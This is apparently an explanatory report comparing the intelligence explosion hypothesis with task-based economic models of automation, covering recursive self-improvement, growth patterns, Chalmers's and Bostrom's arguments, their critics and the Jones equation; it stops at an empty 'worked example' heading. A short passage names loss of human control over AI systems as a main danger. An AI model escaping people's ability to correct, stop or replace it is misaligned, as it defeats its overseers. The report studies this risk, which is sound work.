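# The Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis and Task-Based Models of Automation as Rival Framings of AI Risk

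## Two ways of forecasting what AI will do

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which will do the same, and that machine ability will then quickly far exceed human ability. Task-based models of automation come from labour economics. Economists use them to divide work into tasks and work out how output, wages and employment depend on which tasks machines can do and at what cost.

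Both approaches try to predict how far and how fast machines will take over intellectual work, and what could go wrong as they do. Writers who expect an intelligence explosion worry mostly about the next few years inside a handful of AI companies, while those who use task-based models worry about slower changes across offices, factories and shops. Part of the apparent disagreement comes from using the same words in different senses.

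### Tasks, jobs and automation

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A hotel receptionist's job, for example, includes checking guests in, answering the phone, settling bills and calming people whose rooms aren't ready. Making a product also involves many tasks. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, where the tasks include designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling the parts, checking the quality and getting the phone to a buyer. Technology and cost determine whether craft workers, low-skill workers, people working alongside computerised equipment, or robots do the assembly.

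A task is automatable when a machine can do it as well as a person at no greater cost, and automated when a machine actually does it. A supermarket might keep its cashiers even though self-checkout machines would serve customers as well for the same money, perhaps because shoppers like the cashiers or a contract protects them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for research, where regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing work that AI could already do. It is easy to mistake a forecast of what machines will be able to do for a forecast of what they will do.

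### AI research and what goes into it

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) breaks it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For example, a researcher who suspects that duplicate web pages in the training data make a language model worse might write code to remove them, train one small model with the duplicates and one without, and compare the scores. AI could do some or all of these steps, so the paper treats automation as a matter of degree, ranging from people using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of AI systems running the whole process.

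Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or carry out experiments. The same hardware can serve any of these purposes, but time used for one is unavailable for the others. Authors sometimes use the term for only one of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models only the compute that runs finished AI systems, and warns that shortages of compute for training or experiments could block progress in ways the model does not describe.

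Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or by half about every nine months on average. The researchers call this a simple measure. A fuller one would also count how well models do at practical tasks and allow for gains that differ between small and large models.

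An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a café hires 10% more staff for the same kitchen and serves 5% more customers, the elasticity of customers served with respect to staff is about 0.5. If Y = X<sup>a</sup>, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is the exponent a. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If each extra 1% of customers raises the café's profit by 0.8%, the elasticity of profit (before the wages of these staff) with respect to staff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Modellers use the same arithmetic to trace how an improvement in AI affects research and how that research in turn improves AI.

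### Improvement, acceleration and explosion

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which in turn contribute more, whether or not progress speeds up. Ord (2026) uses the term this broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, even for cases where people still do almost all the work or the gains soon stop. Other authors reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. On the broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way, and the term alone doesn't imply that progress is fast or dangerous.

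Self-sustaining acceleration is the much stronger claim that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. A savings account at 5% interest grows without further deposits, but always at 5%. If the bank raised the interest rate every time the balance doubled, the account's growth would accelerate by itself. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a past speed-up would not be enough to show that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

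*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has a second meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a mathematical property, AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. From here on, this report calls that property a "singularity" and uses "intelligence explosion" only in the first sense, years of progress in months or less. Tadepalli defines a "software-driven intelligence explosion" as what this report calls self-sustaining acceleration, with compute and human labour fixed. In that model, the distinction between self-sustaining acceleration and a singularity doesn't matter, because the same conditions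 produce both.

It generally matters whether a forecast describes an intelligence explosion, self-sustaining acceleration or a singularity. A lasting jump to ten times today's pace would be an intelligence explosion, but it would not be a singularity or self-sustaining acceleration, because the pace rises once and then holds. Acceleration that adds a tiny amount to the pace every decade could be self-sustaining without resembling an explosion for a very long time. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects literal infinity. A model with a singularity must stop matching reality before the date of the singularity, though it may fit well over a large range of capabilities until then.

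### Growth patterns

The easiest way to tell growth patterns apart is to look at how a quantity's doubling time changes. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech the word means fast. Money at 2% interest grows exponentially, and it doubles about every 35 years. Growth is slower than exponential if each doubling takes longer than the last, and faster if doubling times keep shrinking towards zero. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time.

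| Pattern | Years that successive doublings take | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 2, 3, 4, 5, … | between 8 and 16 |
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 32 |
| Faster than exponential, no singularity | 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … | more than a trillion trillion |
| Faster than exponential, with a singularity | 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | none: infinite at year 4 |

The last row is a 1985 thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, which Ord retells. In it, AI supplies the labour that keeps computing speeds doubling. Each doubling makes the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to four years. In the third row, the doublings also get shorter without limit, but too slowly for the total time to be finite (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit).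 Growth becomes extremely fast, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite.

The third pattern, which lies between exponential growth and a singularity, is easy to overlook because the equation economists usually start from cannot produce it. In that equation, the rate of progress is proportional to some power r of the level already reached. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1, and there is a singularity when r is anything above 1. Ord objects that modellers who rely on this equation fail to distinguish two very different kinds of explosive growth.

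For current AI, forecasters probably cite the doubling time of the time horizon most often. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Tadepalli reports that the horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks assembled by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. This growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time keeps falling.

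Whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially also depends on how they are measured, and the claim means little until the measure is specified. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and linear growth on one scale can be exponential on another. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, measure capability as the exponential of a benchmark index, so a steady gain in index points becomes, by construction, a constant doubling time. They note that the choice of scale does not change the overall strength of the feedback loop they are testing.

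### The two framings compared

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". In economics, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, Joseph Zeira published a forerunner of today's task models in 1998, and David Autor and two co-authors first used the approach to study inequality systematically in 2003.

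| | Intelligence explosion | Task-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | An AI system and its successors | The task |
| Driver of change | AI systems doing AI R&D | Machines becoming able to do particular tasks, or cheaper at them |
| Quantity forecast | The pace of AI progress | Share of tasks automated; wages, employment and output |
| Main danger | Loss of human control | Lower wages for displaced workers, inequality, a smaller share of income for labour |
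| Leading proponents | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Tom Davidson | Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo, David Autor |

Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape outcomes. Chan and colleagues also fear that capabilities would outpace society's ability to adapt, and that whoever commands the systems could escape the usual checks on power. In the task literature, the dangers have a partial remedy. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage counterbalances automation and raises the demand for labour. It is doubtful that this would still work in an intelligence explosion, since new tasks take time to appear and machines might take them over almost at once.

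The two framings conflict most sharply over the tasks that machines cannot yet do. In Good's account, a machine that is good enough at design sets off an intelligence explosion. In a task-based model, the tasks that machines still can't do may greatly limit progress. Tasks are complements when more of one cannot make up for a lack of another, so the scarce one becomes the bottleneck. A phone maker with unlimited cameras but no screens, for example, cannot ship any phones. Similarly, an AI system could be superhuman at nine tenths of research but speed it up much less than that suggests if people still have to do the remaining tenth. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, list hard-to-automate tasks among the factors that could prevent one, and acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow progress.

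The two sides can also draw different lessons from the same evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Someone forecasting from tasks would see this as direct evidence that automation of the wider economy has been slow. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would consider it weak evidence, because AI companies use new systems internally first and the loop could speed up there with little sign of it outside. Both readings would be correct in the "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues model, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

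So the framings differ more in emphasis than in logic, and both apply to AI research, which also consists of tasks. Tadepalli takes a task-based model that economists built for the whole economy and applies it to AI research alone. In this model, progress feeds back into research because AI becomes able to do a larger share of the tasks and gets more done per unit of compute on the tasks it already does. Acceleration sustains itself only if both happen fast enough. It does not require full automation, and people always keep some of the tasks in this model. With inputs drawn from recent data, 49% of simulations accelerate, so breaking research into tasks does not by itself support the sceptics.

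Several authors work in both traditions. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, published an early formal model of rapid AI takeoff in 2023. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at Anthropic, an AI company. Both co-wrote the warning by Chan and colleagues. With two other economists, they also built a growth model that covers the automation of both hardware and software research. They found that an intelligence explosion could in principle overcome the bottlenecks if both kinds of research were automated quickly enough.

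## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to its premises

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

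One step of improvement does follow from Good's argument. If people built the machine, and it is better at design than they are, it can build something better than itself. But Good didn't show how big that step would be, how long it would take, or whether later steps would be as big. His successors have argued about those questions ever since.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

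1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on research, or an AI+ with no wish to build a successor. An AI+ that tried to build something better but wasn't clever enough would make premise 3 false rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are a lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, their consensus was that the US government wouldn't try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build AI+ first.

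In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. AI++ could therefore arrive on this schedule without an intelligence explosion in which years of progress happen in months. Chalmers gets a faster schedule by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than human brains.

Chalmers supports premise 3 with a more careful version of Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. If this also makes it a correspondingly better designer, it can build a system that exceeds it by at least δ, and that system can do the same. Enough of these steps lead to AI++. The reasoning depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

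How far intelligence grows depends heavily on whether this thesis holds. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above that level. The speed of growth also depends on the time per generation, since 49 generations take about four years at one a month but 49 years at one a year.

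### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a formula for the speed of the process in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power (O) is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance (R) is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) writes the formula as dI/dt = O/R, with O = αI + β. The system itself contributes αI, which grows with its intelligence I, and everyone else, such as a team of researchers, contributes β. Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, as Benthall points out, so the formula is more useful for organising intuitions than for making predictions.

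How fast intelligence grows then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets smarter. The table shows three cases, leaving out the outside team for simplicity. Intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, time is in years, and the system's effort is O = I/2.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Intelligence after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: R = 1 | dI/dt = I/2 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 148 |
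| Falling: R = 1/I | dI/dt = I²/2 | 2 | 20 | none: infinite at year 2 |
| Rising: R = I | dI/dt = 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |

With constant recalcitrance, a system that is twice as smart puts in twice the effort and improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. Whether that is alarming depends on the rate. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) offers as the best historical analogy Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles at regular intervals. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for several decades, which was very fast by the standards of most industries, but the doubling time didn't get shorter.

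If recalcitrance falls, the system puts in more effort and each unit of effort achieves more, which produces a singularity. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The formula gives roughly these figures if the outside team alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months and the system's own effort starts equal to the team's. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that he distinguished a slow takeoff over decades or centuries from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was highly likely.

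Benthall added the case of rising recalcitrance. A system might make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, growth falls somewhere between linear and exponential. An intelligence explosion could still happen if outside effort grew enough, but it would be driven by that effort rather than by the system's own intelligence.

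### Objections to premises 1 and 2

Chalmers gives two main arguments for premise 1, that machines will match people. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

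Some critics deny that a computer could match the brain. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any algorithm can do, and John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers replies to Lucas and Penrose that AI doesn't have to be an algorithm. If the brain relies on some exotic physical process, engineers could build that process into a machine. He replies to Searle that the argument concerns behaviour, since a system that produces superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

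The argument from evolution has a subtler problem, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. Even if intelligent life were so improbable that it evolved on very few planets, everyone who asks how easily it evolves would live on one of them, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) agreed that the argument from evolution should play a secondary role and fell back on brain simulation.

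Others thought human-level AI was possible but very far off. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, made this objection in the same symposium, and Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The objection is much weaker now, because AI systems do software and research tasks that no machine could do in 2010, and the time horizon on METR's tasks keeps growing. This progress doesn't prove that machines will match people at everything, but it makes human-level AI "within centuries" look like a very modest claim.

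Premise 2 could fail if human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or if the method that produces AI can't be extended beyond human level. Simulating a brain more accurately, for instance, would only copy an ordinary person more accurately. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit the upper limit of possible intelligence, and that methods such as machine learning are easy to extend. Companies build current AI by machine learning and have kept improving it with more compute and better algorithms, which supports his second point. In several narrow domains, such as chess and Go, machines passed the best humans without slowing down at their level.

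### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all write as if minds could be ranked on a single scale. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers does define them in the published paper, but only by comparison with humans, and he leaves open how to measure intelligence.

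François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a more fundamental version of the objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. A human brain is good at the problems that come with a human body in a human environment, and much of what people can do depends on language, tools and culture outside their heads. On this view, increasing a brain's intelligence would achieve little if the brain were isolated from these things.

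Chalmers anticipated part of this by restating the argument without the concept of intelligence. An ability G is self-amplifying if having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. Programming might be an example, since good programmers can write programs that write programs. If people can build systems with more G than they have, G will explode unless defeaters prevent it. Any other ability H that rises with G will explode too. H could be skill at science, persuasion or war, and these need not be part of a single general intelligence.

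This version avoids the problem of defining intelligence, but it requires showing that H rises with G. A system could keep getting better at writing code without learning much about biology or politics. Chalmers's best reply is that G only needs to rise together with the ability to *build* systems that have H. A superhuman programmer who knows no biology might still be able to write a program that learns it.

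Chalmers says that if intelligence depends on having a body and a culture, engineers can provide both, for example by giving an AI a robotic body and surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Today's language models already get a good deal of human culture from their training text.

Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, and built a set of puzzles called ARC to test it. Even Thorstad, who criticizes the whole argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), suggests this measure as one way to make the notion of intelligence precise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a harder, interactive version that humans can solve completely, rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's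 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So the same systems that write code can also learn unfamiliar puzzles, which weakens the case for treating their abilities as narrow and separate but does not address Chollet's larger point about tools and culture.

### One machine or a whole economy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objects to the focus on a single self-improving machine. In a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, he argued that ability grows through many innovations that spread between firms and countries, so one AI project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has defended a similar position. No individual knows how to make a computer from raw materials, and Vinding argues that even a brilliant machine would depend on the tools and knowledge of everyone else.

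In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) paraphrases Hanson's opposing view, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the paraphrase was fair. On this view, the world economy is full of clever people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. There is no obvious reason why running minds on silicon should change this pattern, and any single AI would be tiny next to an economy of seven billion people.

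Yudkowsky replies that agriculture, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but humans have never been able to use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms they think with. An AI could do the equivalent of all three. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his side of the 2008 debate, considers what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. It argues that expecting chip progress to fall back to its 1998 level would be badly wrong. Better chips help chip designers only a little, because the designers still think at human speed. If the designers ran on the chips, the feedback would be much stronger.

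Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics, k, to separate the possible outcomes, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first self-sustaining man-made reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k if the reaction hadn't depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late. So k determines whether the process sustains itself, and the delay between rounds largely determines how fast it goes. Having to wait for new chip factories would slow an AI as late neutrons slow a reactor, but an AI that can rewrite its own software doesn't have to wait.

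He then describes three possibilities:

- **k well below 1.** Each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work, so improvement soon fizzles out. If a million units of work yield ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 units of improvement, reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the total by only about 0.00001.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up everywhere. This is roughly Hanson's view.
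- **k well above 1, with short delays.** One AI improves itself far faster than anyone can respond. This is roughly Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky supports the last of these with human evolution. He argues that natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence can't have been getting exponentially harder. He admits that this argument is very simplified. Its implications for AI research are also unclear, since evolutionary time isn't the same as research effort. The paper's main proposal is that both sides should write down return-on-investment curves precisely enough for historical evidence to contradict them. He treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

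I think it is easy to read more comfort into Hanson's position than it contains.

In work from 1998 that Yudkowsky cites, Hanson predicted that once machines could do skilled human work, the world economy would double in a month to a year, compared with a couple of decades now. So his objection makes it less likely that a single machine gets far ahead of everyone else, but it doesn't make very fast progress unlikely.

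Hanson also told Chalmers that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that the timing is crucial. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

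### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth over many orders of magnitude is rare, so the claim that AI will grow this way starts out improbable and needs very strong evidence. Fast growth often flattens out. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

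Yudkowsky prefers to study the causes of growth rather than supposedly similar episodes in history, because none of those episodes involved minds that could redesign themselves. That is a fair reason to discount the population example, but it isn't evidence for an explosion. A better reply is that weaker claims require less evidence. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Fitting three years of AI progress into one would take far less growth still, and so far less evidence.

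Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Using AI systems as researchers wouldn't solve this, he argues, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

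This is probably right, and many people who expect an explosion accept it. As Thorstad acknowledges, Davidson and others build diminishing returns into their models. An explosion depends on whether the supply of research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The most instructive case is Moore's law, which Bostrom used as evidence for falling recalcitrance. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes his scenario as a fixed team with a constant budget whose system doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling adds more than the last, so the same effort achieves more and more.

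Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant. According to economists he cites, doubling chip capacity took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, and that Bostrom's formula therefore wouldn't give even exponential growth.

But this conclusion depends on how intelligence relates to hardware. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. By the end, 18 times as much effort was producing yearly gains about three million times as large. If intelligence is proportional to chip capacity, recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula fell almost as steeply as he assumed. It rose only if intelligence grows far more slowly than chip capacity.

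Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power does not produce exponential growth in intelligence, and the other objections rely most on this one. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly. He adds that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, and says that no defender has named one.

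METR's time horizon, which came into use after Thorstad wrote, provides the kind of evidence he asked for. It has doubled every four to seven months, while training compute has doubled every five or six months. On this measure, ability has grown about as fast as computing power, rather than as its logarithm. The comparison is rough because algorithms improved over the same period and the tasks are mostly in software.

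The chess and Go results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on the scale used. Players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument would fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one. It is therefore better to ask how much a more capable AI speeds up research than how many times more intelligent it is.

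Bottlenecks are the next obstacle. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some parts of software may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle, such as buying computing power instead of waiting for new chips. That may often work, but a bottleneck that can't be avoided still limits the speed-up. Even a tenfold speed-up, though, would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

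Finally, Thorstad argues that physical limits eventually stop every process of rapid growth. Chips can take only so much energy before they overheat, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to them. He adds in his reply that speed and numbers might be enough even if nobody could find better algorithms. A system that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond any human institution.

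Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes, as a rough estimate, that once AI can do AI research by itself, efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. With compute held constant, its model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years or more. These odds depend on the researchers' own guesses about the inputs, and a range of ten orders of magnitude shows how little is known about where the limits are. But even if the low end is right, the limits are too distant to prevent an intelligence explosion on their own.

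Benthall argues for a nearer limit, on what a system can achieve by modifying itself. Intelligence depends on prediction, and he models prediction as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of data. A system could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the speed of its hardware.
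- It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose these without data.
- It could get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

So a program cut off from new data and hardware would soon run out of ways to improve. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent just by reasoning about its own code. It has less force against AI research at companies, because they keep adding data and chips and run experiments to find which designs learn best. Benthall himself says the argument isn't decisive and that the outcome depends on how costly hardware and data become.

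### The proportionality thesis

These obstacles matter because they might prevent a smarter system from designing a proportionately better successor. Chalmers offers surprisingly little direct evidence that they won't. He mainly points out that small differences in design ability between people can have huge effects. For example, Turing helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have created nothing important.

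Thorstad is right that this example can't support the thesis. It comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and sceptics can accept that returns were high then. Using it also means equating intelligence with design ability, though there were probably people more intelligent than Turing who could never have designed a computer. And it isn't clear that the difference between Turing and an average person was small.

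A parody from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences makes the gap easier to see. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching people to teach is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Almost nobody expects one, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains in any case. AI may well be different, because engineers can enlarge and copy software in ways they can't with a brain. But that is a claim about the returns to AI research, which Good's argument doesn't establish.

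Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3, and in particular the proportionality thesis. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument may largely depend on the thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. Progress in AI since then has made premises 1 and 2 harder to deny, but it has not settled whether each improvement in AI will make the next one come sooner or only offset the growing difficulty of finding it.

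## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Better AI adds to the supply of research effort, but each discovery leaves harder problems to solve. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for economic growth that accounts for both the amount of research effort and the rising difficulty of discovery. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion use his equation, with AI systems in place of human researchers.

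### The Jones equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

Ȧ = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is how much A rises per year. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, some researchers have the same idea or wait for each other's results, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.

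The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>. If β is 0.5, the growth rate for a given number of researchers falls by 29% every time A doubles. A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and so the number of researchers, to grow exponentially too.

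Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if L<sup>λ</sup> rises at the same rate as A<sup>β</sup>. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, efficiency grows by about 12% a year if research labour grows by 10%. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research labour rises permanently by 1%.

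Now suppose that AI does all the research. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is compute. This assumes that models become cheaper to train and cheaper to run at the same rate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. Replacing L in the Jones equation gives

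Ȧ = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>, or a growth rate of δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If compute is fixed, whether growth accelerates or fades depends on the sign of the exponent λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each improvement adds more to research effort than to the difficulty of further improvement. Growth is exponential if λ and β are equal, and it fades if β is greater. A one-off doubling of compute speeds up research in all three cases, but it can't turn a process that fades into one that accelerates.

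Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months and progress slows. If it needs only three, they take a month and a half and progress speeds up. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling needed.

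Eth and Davidson use r for the returns to research, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 on either definition, but the two generally give different values. With λ = 1 and β = 0.25, r is 4 for Eth and Davidson and 1.75 for Ord. All the returns below are λ/β.

### A worked example

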